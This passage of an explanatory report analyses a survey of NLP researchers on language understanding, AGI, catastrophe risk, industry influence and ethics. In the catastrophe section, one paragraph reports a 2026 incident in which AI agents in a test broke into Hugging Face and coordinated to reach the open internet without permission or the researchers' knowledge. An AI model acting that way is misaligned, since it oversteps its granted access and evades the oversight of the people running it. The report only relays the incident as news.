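| 4-3: Text-only tests can, in principle, measure understanding | 36% | 47% | −11 |

A multimodal model learns from more than one kind of data, such as text and images. Anyone who accepted 4-1 had little reason to reject 4-2, because a multimodal model has everything a text-only model has. If we assume that everyone who accepted 4-1 also accepted 4-2, and ignore small differences in who opted out, about 51% of respondents thought text could be enough for a model to understand language, 16% thought a model would need something besides text, and 33% thought neither kind of model could understand language.

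The 16% are closest to Bender and Koller, whose argument allows for models that connect words to images, as Moore points out. The 33% must have had some other objection, because the argument about form doesn't rule out multimodal models. They weren't simply asking for a body, since 4-2 mentioned sensor and actuator data, and actuator data are records of what a robot's motors do. Some may have thought that understanding requires a social life or conscious experience. Trott notes in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* that people often confuse the question of understanding with the question of consciousness, although he leaves open whether the two are related.

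At least 15% of respondents must have thought that a model could learn to understand language from text (4-1), but that text-only tests couldn't show whether it had (4-3). These views are consistent. For example, suppose two people study a book about wild mushrooms. One learns from it how to recognise a chanterelle, and the other memorises the sentences. Both might pass a written exam, and you would have to take them into the woods to see which one could recognise a chanterelle.

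Researchers also had practical reasons to distrust such tests. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which BERT had to reason about arguments and scored nearly as well as people. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to many of the answers. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

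A better test would avoid that mistake, and 4-3 did include the words "in principle". Moore's objection is more basic. He thinks a system must behave reliably to count as understanding, but that reliable behaviour may not be enough and researchers may need to look inside the model. The statement also mentioned only "classification or language generation benchmarks", so someone who would trust a long, probing conversation might still have disagreed. Most respondents (88%) thought the field focused too much on benchmarks.

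The opposite combination also makes sense. In the octopus story, A finds out that something is wrong with the octopus purely from its messages. A respondent persuaded by the story could conclude that no model trained only on text would ever understand language, and that a good enough text-only test would show this.

### An even split made of two majorities

In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed with statement 4-1, compared with 31% in Europe. This 30-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The margins of error are about 7 points for the 189 American respondents and 10 points for the roughly 75 European ones, so the gap would still be at least 17 points after allowing for chance.

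If only these two regions counted, an even split would require 63% of respondents to be American:

0.63 × 61 + 0.37 × 31 ≈ 50

Americans made up 72% of these two groups in the survey and 55% among the ACL's members. The result crosses 50% at a share between those figures, but it stays close to 50% for any reasonable mix, so "split in half" fairly describes the total.

Researchers were split in half overall, but the audience a researcher meets is likely to lean one way. A speaker at a European workshop who assumes that text-only models could understand language can expect more than two in three listeners to disagree, while an American audience would lean towards agreeing by three to two. The minority is large in both places, so the organisers' advice not to take either answer for granted still holds. Where someone lives is also a weak predictor of their opinion, since the correlation between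 living in the United States and agreeing was only 0.22.

Men were more likely to agree than women (58% against 37%). This difference affects the total less, because the survey had about the same proportions of men and women as the ACL. Men were also about twice as likely to think that text-only tests could measure understanding (43% against 21%). The published breakdowns treat one characteristic at a time, so they don't show whether the differences by gender and region overlap.

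Michael and colleagues don't explain the regional divide. It might come from different expectations about the technology, or from stricter use of the word "understand" in European departments. The survey didn't define the word, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The cost of an undefined word

Moore's paper, which came out a few months after the survey, shows how much the answer can depend on the definition of understanding. He distinguishes understanding as mapping, which links words to their meanings; understanding as reliability, which means responding as dependably as a person would; and understanding as representation, which depends on the system's inner workings. A future model trained only on text might converse as well as any person but have inner workings nothing like a human mind. It would understand language by the reliability standard but not by the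 representation standard. By the mapping standard, the answer would depend on whether Bender and Koller are right.

The organisers reasonably worried that defining "understand" would settle the question in advance. A definition based on communicative intent would have nearly ruled out text-only models, and one based on reliable behaviour would have nearly decided the question in their favour.

Many respondents wanted a definition of "understand," but only 3–5%, or 10 to 16 people, called any given question ill-posed. This suggests that most respondents could find a meaning for the word, though they may not have had the same one in mind.

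The organisers could have left "understand" undefined and added a multiple-choice question asking respondents which sense they had in mind. That would have helped to separate disagreement about what models could do from disagreement about what to call it. Without that question, the 51% is good evidence that researchers should explain what they mean by "understand" before using it in a paper, but weaker evidence about what they expected from the technology.

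### The debate since 2022

In a 2023 review in PNAS, Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be different modes of understanding, with different strengths and limits, so the question may not have a yes-or-no answer. On this view, a model that relies on an enormous store of statistical patterns and a person who relies on a few compact concepts might each do better on some problems.

Most leading systems now learn from images as well as text, so they fall under 4-2 and can no longer be used to test 4-1. Many companies also train models by having them write programs, run them, and learn from the results. Bender and Koller's imaginary Java learner couldn't learn what programs do because it never saw one run. Their argument therefore no longer applies to these models' knowledge of code, though it may still apply to their knowledge of most other things.

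Philosophers have questioned whether a model needs its own contact with the world. Hilary Putnam said in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell. In 2024 the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued that a language model's words might likewise refer to real things just because the people who wrote its training text were talking about those things. If they are right, Bender and Koller are wrong to treat text as only form. But someone can refer to elms while knowing almost nothing about them, so reference alone doesn't amount to much understanding.

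Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have looked for the internal representations that Moore considers important. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. So a system trained only on sequences of symbols had built a model of what the symbols described.

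Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board, while text leaves out most of what its writers knew. But there is similar evidence from large language models. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked one for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that it represented "Texas" internally before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento".

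These experiments are evidence against the idea that language models only repeat phrases they have seen. Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller would probably not be persuaded, because they could say that the model has learned how the words "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" relate to each other without connecting any of them to a place. The evidence has changed a lot since 2022, but mostly on questions that don't affect this objection.

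In *Machine understanding*, a review by researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues write that language models "appear to possess some understanding of language". They also write that people use evidence about machine understanding to judge whether AI systems are safe and intelligent.

Later surveys don't show whether NLP researchers have changed their minds. The 29% who called current systems intelligent in the survey by Højer and colleagues can't be compared with the 51% who agreed with 4-1, because 4-1 asked whether a text-only model could ever understand language, not whether existing systems are intelligent. A person could reasonably think that a model understands language but isn't intelligent, or the reverse. Repeating 4-1 with its original wording would show whether opinion about text-only models has changed, but it would reveal little about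 opinion on the multimodal systems that most researchers now use.

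## Artificial general intelligence and the risk of catastrophe

Four of the survey's statements dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the largest effects AI might have on society. AGI usually means AI with broadly human-level abilities, but respondents used their own definitions, as they did with "understand". By 2022, GPT-3 and PaLM had revived arguments about when AGI might arrive and whether the field was moving towards it.

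| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1: Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | +2 |
| 3-2: Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| 3-3: Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | +16 |
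| 3-4: Decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% | −1 |

### AGI as a priority and as a prospect

The abstract of Michael and colleagues' 2022 paper describes respondents as split "almost exactly in half" on the importance of AGI, which is a loose description of 58 to 42. The margin of error from chance is 5 or 6 points, so a modest majority of respondents favoured making AGI a priority. It is less certain that most of the target population did, because the organisers didn't sample at random.

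Some researchers think AGI is obviously coming soon, and others think the idea is obviously ill-defined. The organisers' advice to take neither side for granted applies here too.

People who accepted one of the two AGI statements tended to accept the other. Of those who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% also thought recent models were significant steps towards it, compared with 37% of those who didn't. Multiplying these figures by the 58% and the 42% gives a rough division of the respondents:

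| | Recent models are significant steps towards AGI | They are not |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a priority | 43% | 15% |
| AGI should not be a priority | 16% | 26% |

So almost a third of respondents accepted one statement and rejected the other. Both combinations make sense. Statement 3-1 was about *understanding* the potential development of AGI, so someone who thought GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI might still want researchers to study the idea, if only to answer exaggerated claims from companies. Someone impressed by GPT-3 might prefer to leave the consequences to economists and governments.

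Some of the disagreement must also come from the missing definition. Surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 according to its *FAQ*, show how much a definition can matter. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, states that respondents saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and of every occupation being automated by 2098. The researchers who ran the survey couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap between two descriptions that sound so similar. The NLP respondents of 2022 had no shared description, so two people on opposite sides of statement 3-2 may have had quite different machines in mind.

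### Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution

Statement 3-3 got the most agreement of the four, and it was the only one on which respondents misjudged their colleagues' views by much. They predicted 57% agreement, the same as for 3-2. Perhaps they expected colleagues who were sceptical about AGI to be equally sceptical about 3-3.

Statement 3-3 concerns the automation of labour and doesn't mention AGI. A collection of fairly narrow systems for translating, transcribing and answering customers could restructure an economy even if none of them were generally intelligent. Michael and colleagues report that 23% of respondents accepted 3-3 while rejecting the idea that AGI should be a priority. They conclude that researchers can discuss the large-scale effects of their work without first settling the argument about AGI.

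The 73% who agreed still made only a weak commitment, that AI "could plausibly" bring such changes, good or bad, at some point this century. The Industrial Revolution is also a hard standard to apply in a 20-minute survey, so some people may have answered an easier question, such as the organisers' example, "will AI make things very weird and different pretty soon?"

At least 37% of respondents thought a revolution plausible but not a catastrophe, since 73% accepted 3-3 and only 36% accepted 3-4.

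### The wording of the catastrophe statement

Statement 3-4 called it "plausible" that, within this century, AI or machine learning systems could make decisions leading to a catastrophe no less severe than all-out nuclear war. Respondents criticised the statement heavily in the comment box, and almost every part of it is ambiguous.

"Plausible" can mean that nothing rules a claim out, or that the claim is probably true. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could read the word either way and that the difference is great when the subject is a global catastrophe. The word "could" weakens the survey statement further, because someone reading it literally only had to find it plausible that such a catastrophe was possible to agree.

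The time limit also made agreement easier. Even a risk of one in a thousand per year adds up to about 7.5% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, and a risk of one in 200 per year adds up to about 32%.

The phrase "decisions made by AI" divided respondents. Some called the idea of AI causing a nuclear war ridiculous, because nobody would ever hand it the "big red button". Others pictured AI in a minor role, such as supplying one of several warning signals, and thought a mistake could be disastrous if relations between countries were tense enough. Both groups seem to have been thinking about nuclear war itself, but the statement used it only as a measure of severity, so a pandemic or a long collapse of the food supply could also have qualified.

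Other respondents objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the training data and the design, decide how to test a system, and decide to use it. A respondent who held this view could fear an AI disaster as much as anyone and still reject the statement. So could someone whose main worry was terrorists using AI to design a weapon, because the terrorists would make the decision to attack.

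Events in 2026 have made the "red button" objection harder to sustain. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, though nobody had given them access. The incident was far from a catastrophe, however, and the respondents who objected to the word "decisions" could reply that people had designed both the agents and the faulty test.

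The comparison with nuclear war also put off some respondents, who commented that it was far too strong and that they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues infer that 36% underestimates how many respondents were seriously concerned about harm from AI, which is reasonable for harm in general. But the figure may include people who thought a catastrophe was barely conceivable and never worried about it, so it could be too high as an estimate of how many seriously feared something on the scale of nuclear war.

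Nobody tested a milder version of the statement on the same respondents, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an idea of how much the threshold matters. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI and defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a sum far less than the damage from a nuclear war. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if the world carried on as usual.

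Even small changes in wording affect the answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the share of respondents who saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the question's wording, according to results quoted by IFLScience.

### What the 36% measures

The 36% is a share of respondents, not the probability they gave to a catastrophe. The survey doesn't provide the information needed to calculate that probability.

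An invented example shows why. Imagine two fields with 100 researchers each, in which everyone has privately estimated the probability of a catastrophe. In the first field, people call anything above 1% plausible. There, 36 people put the probability at 5% and 64 put it at 0.5%, so the average is

0.36 × 5 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 2.1%

In the second field, people call something plausible only if its probability is above 30%. There, 36 people say 50% and 64 say 10%, and the average is

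0.36 × 50 + 0.64 × 10 = 24.4%

In both fields, 36% of researchers would agree with statement 3-4, although the average researcher in the second field sees the danger as more than ten times greater.

Among respondents who took a side, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Some headlines blurred the distinction between this and expecting one. The figure could be that high even if no one thought a catastrophe more likely than not, and it includes people who chose "weakly agree". Since fewer than 20% of respondents opted out of any given statement, the 36% represents between 94 and 118 people.

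The other 64% include people who thought the catastrophe impossible, people who thought it possible but not plausible, and people who disliked the comparison or the word "decisions", so they didn't necessarily feel safe.

### Women and under-represented minorities

Women (46%) and people who considered themselves members of an under-represented minority in NLP (53%) agreed with statement 3-4 more often than respondents as a whole. The margin of error is about 11 points for each group, because only 81 women and 85 members of minorities completed the survey. The two groups probably overlap, since some women may have counted themselves as under-represented because women are a minority in the field. The published figures don't separate the two.

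Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology, perhaps because existing technology has harmed them disproportionately. In the 2022 version of the paper, they also wondered whether minorities expected to suffer from more powerful AI before society as a whole did. The survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons, so these explanations are speculative.

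The guess is plausible about trust. Someone who has watched companies release a face recognition system that works badly on dark skin has reason to doubt that they will handle more powerful systems carefully. It is less convincing about what respondents expected to happen, because a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war would spare hardly anyone. Some of those who agreed may have had a different kind of catastrophe in mind.

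The result is hard to reconcile with a common criticism of talk about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' view that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from the harm AI already does, for example through discrimination. If concern about distant catastrophes competed with concern about discrimination, the people most exposed to discrimination would probably be the least interested in statement 3-4, but they were the most likely to agree with it.

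### Optimists who thought catastrophe plausible

In the survey's section on ethics, 87% of respondents agreed that future NLP research would have a net positive impact on the world. According to a footnote in the paper, 32% of this group also accepted statement 3-4, that a catastrophe is plausible, compared with 60% of those who didn't expect NLP's impact to be good.

The share of all respondents who held both views should therefore be

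0.87 × 32 ≈ 28%

Adding the pessimists gives 0.87 × 32 + 0.13 × 60 ≈ 36%, which matches the overall agreement with 3-4. The paper's text, however, reports that 23% held both views.

A different denominator may explain the discrepancy. The 32% presumably leaves out people who took no side, as most of the paper's percentages do, while the 23% may be a share of all 327 respondents. In that case about 75 people held both views. For them to make up 32% of the optimists, about 57 respondents (17%) would need to have opted out of at least one of the two statements. That is quite possible given the usual opt-out rates, but the paper doesn't explain how the organisers calculated either figure.

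The main text of the 2023 version also mistakenly attaches the 23% to statements 6-1 (NLP's impact so far has been good) and 3-3 (revolutionary change is plausible). Those statements got 89% and 73% agreement, so at least 62% of respondents must have accepted both. The appendix gives the correct statement numbers, 6-2 and 3-4.

Whichever figure is right, most people who found a catastrophe plausible were optimists, about 78% by the footnote's figures. Respondents with doubts about NLP's future were more likely to find a catastrophe plausible, but there were only about 40 of them, so the 60% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

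Michael and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the views. Respondents may not have taken "plausible" to mean likely, or they may have thought the potential benefits large enough to outweigh the risk. A respondent who judged NLP's impact by its most likely outcome wouldn't have needed to weigh the benefits against the risk. A third possibility is that the views are compatible because one statement was about language research, while the other covered any AI or machine learning system, including missile guidance software. A translation researcher might think her own field harmless and still worry about other uses of AI.

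Machine learning researchers gave similarly mixed answers in 2023. VentureBeat reported that 68% of participants in the AI Impacts survey thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, while close to 58% called extremely bad outcomes a "nontrivial possibility".

### Later surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asks respondents how likely they think it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for 2023. For the latest round, which researchers answered in December 2024, Portfolio gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. None of these numbers is comparable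 with the NLP survey's 36%. The 36% is a share of people, whereas the median is a typical probability. The 51% is also a share of people, but AI Impacts' analysis applied one threshold to everybody, while each NLP respondent decided what counted as plausible. The events differ as well, because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity, and humans could lose power permanently without that many deaths. AI Impacts also didn't limit its question to this century or to decisions made by AI. Finally, it recruited people who had published in six venues, such as the machine learning conference NeurIPS, none of which belongs to the ACL. Because the 1,580 respondents in the latest round are a different group from the one Michael's team surveyed, the rise in the median from 5% to 10% is no evidence that NLP researchers became more worried.

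### AGI among researchers since 2022

In 2023, Michael and colleagues considered how opinion might have changed and pointed to a paper published that spring by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. The paper argued that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI, which is the claim of statement 3-2 applied to a newer model.

Expectations in machine learning did shift. In the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey, respondents saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. A year later the date was 2047, and by December 2024 it was 2042. The largest change came in the year ChatGPT appeared. The sample may explain part of that change, because AI Impacts went from two conferences to six publication venues in 2023. But the date moved another five years closer in the next round, which also recruited from six venues. If NLP researchers changed their minds in a similar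 way, statement 3-2 would probably get more than 57% agreement today.

A small poll suggests that researchers' views on AGI have both shifted and become more varied. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI or machine learning. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it couldn't be built. More than half (52.4%) believed that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, though someone could believe this and still think today's models are a significant step toward it.

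With so few respondents, the 22.3% has a margin of error of about 8 points. About 23 people said that AGI existed, but only about 20 said outright that current methods were sufficient to reach it, so at least three of them must have given a different answer about methods. They may have said that the methods "might" be sufficient, as 26.2% of all respondents did.

Statement 3-1 is harder to track, because a researcher can expect AGI without wanting to work on it, or can want colleagues to study its risks while thinking it is far off. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, which included NLP researchers, only 16.2% of respondents saw developing intelligent systems as a research goal. This is far below the 58% who wanted AGI to be a priority in 2022, but building something is a different aim from understanding its benefits and risks. "Intelligent" is also a broader word than AGI, and the respondents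 came from several fields.

VentureBeat reported a strong consensus among respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey that AI safety research should be a priority. Most of them would presumably have accepted at least the part of statement 3-1 about risk. These surveys are consistent with a research community in which few people pursue human-level AI themselves but many want someone to study what it might do. They don't establish how ACL authors in particular would split on the question.

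The surveys also predate a change in the debate over AI risk. Højer and colleagues collected their answers around the end of 2024, at about the same time as AI Impacts ran its latest round. According to Insider.gr, people who predicted disaster from AI seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, and most attention went to the technology's economic prospects and dangers. The break-in at Hugging Face and similar disclosures by other developers followed. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at the risks, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

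In a Cybernews poll a few weeks later, 30.4% of the researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Almost half (48.5%) still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so some must have combined optimism with serious concern, as many NLP researchers had in 2022.

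## Industry, ethics, and which opinions went together

Nineteen of the survey's 32 statements were about NLP as a profession: who steers it, how good its research is and what responsibilities its members have to the rest of the world. The first eleven came from the sections on the state of the field and on promising research.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1: Private firms have too much influence over the field | 77% | 61% |
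| 1-2: Industry is more likely than academia to produce the next decade's most-cited papers | 86% | 64% |
| 1-3: An "NLP winter" will come within 10 years | 30% | 38% |
| 1-4: An "NLP winter" will come within 30 years | 62% | 51% |
| 1-5: Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| 1-6: Anonymity during review is worth restricting how authors share papers | 63% | 51% |
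| 5-2: The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| 5-3: Most recent research on model architectures is on the wrong track | 37% | 38% |
| 5-4: The same for open-ended language generation | 41% | 37% |
| 5-5: The same for explainable models | 50% | 36% |
| 5-6: The same for interpreting black-box models | 42% | 35% |

### Industry's share of the leading work

The paper's text gives 74% and 82% for the two statements about industry, but its charts give 77% and 86%. The text and charts probably use different denominators. If 4 or 5% of respondents took no side, counting them would lower 77% to 74% and 86% to 82%. The charts' figures are the right ones to compare with the predictions.

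At least 63% of respondents both expected companies to write the most-cited papers and thought companies had too much influence. Some commented that citations are a poor measure of a paper's value. Michael and colleagues suggest that respondents held both views because they worried that companies alone controlled systems such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and that companies' widely cited work may have drawn effort away from other kinds of research.

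The forecast about citations runs to 2032, but there is already some indirect evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a list of notable AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies made 87, universities made one, and five were joint projects between companies and universities. A high citation rate is one of Epoch AI's reasons for listing a model, but a university group could write one of the decade's most-cited papers about a new test or training method without building a notable model.

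The same figures bear on the complaint about influence. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and 45 were available only or mainly through an API. API access, which some academics objected to in 2020 when they dismissed "API science", is now the most common kind of release.

### Winter, by the survey's definition

In the survey, an NLP winter meant that funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak. Anyone who expects a winter within 10 years should also expect one within 30, so about 32% of respondents must have expected it to come between 2032 and 2052. This figure is approximate because an unusually large number of people said they were insufficiently informed on these two statements.

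Michael and colleagues list several things a respondent might have had in mind, such as progress stalling or a few rich companies ending up doing all the important work. Some respondents commented that NLP might merge into the rest of AI. If so, a lot of money could go into language technology while "NLP" disappeared from job advertisements.

Funding for AI has grown so far. Quartz, summarising Stanford's 2026 report, puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but notes that the Chinese figure leaves out a great deal of state funding. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), another summary, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, with the new graduates going into academia and not industry. That could mean that companies were hiring fewer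 of them, though the summary gives no reason. These figures cover AI as a whole, so they rule out a general collapse but can't show what happened to jobs in NLP.

A boom also makes it easier for a later decline to count as a winter. If funding rose from 10 units in 2022 to 40 by 2027 and then fell to 20 by 2031, that would be a winter by the survey's definition, even though funding would still be twice its 2022 level.

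### Dubious research and wrong tracks

Two-thirds of respondents thought that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, though some of them weren't sure what should count as "dubious". The word could mean that a study asks a confused question and gets a meaningless answer. A milder reading is that the result is sound but trivial, or that it wouldn't hold up on other data. The organisers note that the milder reading wouldn't set NLP apart from other sciences, and cite John Ioannidis's 2005 paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*.

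The complaint about benchmarks got 88% agreement, more than any other criticism in the survey, but the field has not acted on it. A higher score gives authors a quick way to show progress and reviewers a quick way to check it, so even researchers who dislike the focus on benchmarks have reasons to pursue higher scores in their own papers.

Opinion was much more divided on the four research directions. The organisers chose directions that people had already criticised in print. In explainability, for example, many researchers had used "attention", the weights a network gives to different words, to explain why it produced an answer. *Attention is not Explanation* challenged this in 2019, and *Attention is not not Explanation* replied the same year. Half of the respondents thought that most work on explainable models was on the wrong track. Fewer, 42%, thought the same of related work on interpreting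 black-box models, which tries to work out what a finished network is doing.

The phrase "on the wrong track" was deliberately vague, and one respondent asked whether it meant asking the wrong question or finding the wrong solution. Many others said they didn't know enough to judge, so these percentages come from a somewhat smaller group. Even so, roughly 30% or more of respondents must have thought most NLP research was dubious without thinking architecture research was on the wrong track. They were dissatisfied either with some other part of the field or with how people carry out research, whatever its direction.

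### The rule on posting papers under review

The ACL's conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. Posting a paper online under the author's name can reveal who wrote it, so the ACL used to forbid this from one month before the submission deadline until the author got a decision. Authors could still post an anonymous version. NeurIPS and other machine learning conferences were much less strict, and people argued fiercely on Twitter about whether the ACL should loosen its policy too.

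Sixty-three percent of respondents thought anonymity valuable enough to justify restrictions, with 77% of women and 58% of men agreeing. The organisers suggest that women may have experienced more discrimination, or have more reason to fear it, when reviewers can see authors' names.

The ACL nevertheless dropped the ban on 12 January 2024, when it adopted the recommendations of a working group. ACL officers told authors that the change would apply from the 15 February deadline. Submissions must still be anonymous, but authors may post and discuss their work under their own names at any time, though the ACL warns them not to overpublicise it. ACL Rolling Review, the society's shared reviewing service, said it would favour reviews by people who didn't know who the authors were. The new policy was still in the ACL author guidelines in August 2026.

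The society's executive committee abolished a kind of restriction that a majority of respondents had supported about a year and a half earlier. Opinion may have shifted in that time. Some respondents may also have supported restrictions in general but disliked this one, because a blackout of several months is a long time in a field where a result can be out of date by the time the reviews arrive.

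### Eight statements on ethics

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 6-1: NLP's impact on the world so far is good, on net | 89% | 73% |
| 6-2: NLP's future impact will be good, on net | 87% | 71% |
| 6-3: Building and releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 59% | 57% |
| 6-4: Ethics can sometimes be at odds with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| 6-5: Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
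| 6-6: Building systems to predict psychological characteristics is inherently unethical | 48% | 55% |
| 6-7: The carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern | 60% | 58% |
| 6-8: Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |

Respondents were more positive about their field's effect on the world than about its research. At least 56% thought both that NLP had done good and that most of its papers were dubious. These views are compatible if a few papers do most of the good.

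The misuse statement doesn't define "easily" or specify how a system is released. A program that writes fluent text in anyone's style is easy to misuse if anybody can download it, and harder if a company screens its customers. Women were again more likely to agree (74% against 53% of men). The code of ethics the ACL has adopted sets a lower standard, since it requires professionals only to consider whether people will use their work responsibly.

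The 26% who disagreed with 6-4, the statement that ethics and scientific progress can conflict, may include some of the people who cared about ethics most. In the comments, several respondents argued that unethical "progress" doesn't deserve the name, or that it always turns out to be pseudoscience. None wrote that ethical problems were easy to solve or less important than progress.

Only a quarter accepted statement 6-5, that better data and more accurate models could in principle solve the main ethical problems of current machine learning systems. The others may have had in mind cases like face recognition, where better training data may fix a program that fails on dark skin, but greater accuracy makes things worse if a government uses the program to track protesters.

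Statement 6-6 grouped emotions, gender identity and sexual orientation as "psychological characteristics", and many respondents objected. These characteristics differ in how long they usually last and in whether the law protects them. Others said the ethics depended on what information the system received, or that a few carefully considered uses might be acceptable, in which case the work would not be "inherently" unethical. The organisers think a future survey should split the statement up, and its 48% agreement is weak evidence of what respondents thought about any one of these uses.

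On concerns about carbon, the organisers cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest machine learning projects grew 300,000-fold in the six years to 2019, or doubled about every four months. They also cite a 2022 paper in which David Patterson and colleagues argued that the carbon footprint of training would soon level off and then shrink. Stanford HAI's figures don't look like a plateau. It estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, emitted the equivalent of 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide, and it reports that the power capacity of AI data centres has risen to 29.6 gigawatts. The data centre figure covers running models as well as training them, so it doesn't test Patterson's claim directly.

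The organisers meant statement 6-8 as a weak claim that there should be *any* rules on developing and using NLP systems, but 59% rejected it. Respondents wanted to know whether general laws on privacy or energy counted, and whether the statement was about building systems or using them. Someone who thought existing privacy law was enough could have marked "disagree" without being hostile to regulation. At least 18% of respondents thought that releasing an easily misused system was unethical but didn't want governments to regulate, so they saw it as a matter for individual researchers or the profession.

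### Which answers went together

To find out which opinions tended to go together, Michael's team calculated rank correlations. A rank correlation measures how closely people's order on one statement, from firm disagreement to firm agreement, matches their order on another. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The organisers placed people who opted out in the middle of the scale. That is a doubtful place for someone who called a question ill-posed, but Michael and colleagues got nearly identical results without them. Nine of the ten strongest links between statements in different sections of the survey were these:

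| One statement | Another statement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms have too much influence | Too much focus on scale | +0.43 |
| Recent models are steps towards AGI | Text-only models could understand language | +0.42 |
| Most NLP research is dubious | Architecture research is on the wrong track | +0.40 |
| Too much focus on scale | Carbon footprint is a major concern | +0.38 |
| Linguistic structure is necessary | Text-only models could understand language | −0.38 |
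| Too much focus on scale | Text-only models could understand language | −0.35 |
| Private firms have too much influence | Carbon footprint is a major concern | +0.35 |
| Linguistic structure is necessary | NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | +0.35 |
| Too much focus on scale | Linguistic structure is necessary | +0.34 |

A correlation can't show which of two opinions came first. Respondents in the first row may have turned against scale because they already disliked the companies that could afford it, or the reverse may be true.

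Both versions of the paper list a tenth link, a correlation of 0.38 between believing that most research is dubious and believing that multimodal models could understand language. Neither version explains it. It looks odd next to the other links, and a mistyped statement number seems possible.

Michael and colleagues see two rough positions in the survey answers. An "LM optimist" thinks language models can understand language and that scaling may lead to AGI. An "LM pessimist" thinks the field overrates scale and should learn more from linguistics and other sciences. They add that the correlations are weak to moderate and that people don't divide cleanly into these two groups.

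Researchers leaned toward optimism or pessimism, but the correlations between their opinions are too weak to divide them cleanly into two camps. If two statements each split people evenly, with only "agree" and "disagree" to choose from, a correlation of 0.42 means that 71% of those who accept one also accept the other. Optimists and pessimists are supposed to differ on whether text-only models could understand language, whether linguistic structure is necessary, and whether the field focuses too much on scale. The three correlations between these issues average about 0.36 in size, so under the same assumptions about 68% of people would take the same side on any two of them. For that to hold on all three pairs, about 52% must be consistent optimists or consistent pessimists, while the other 48% mix the two. If the answers were unrelated, 25% would be consistent by chance. The real answers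 came on a finer scale and didn't split evenly, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### The principal components

The organisers also analysed all the answers together, using principal component analysis. If you measured the height, arm length, leg length and shoe size of a thousand adults, the measurements would vary together, so one number, overall size, would capture most of the differences between people. Principal component analysis finds such numbers automatically. It first finds the combination of measurements along which people differ most, then the next such combination unrelated to the first, and so on. Each combination is called a component, and it "explains" some percentage of the total variation.

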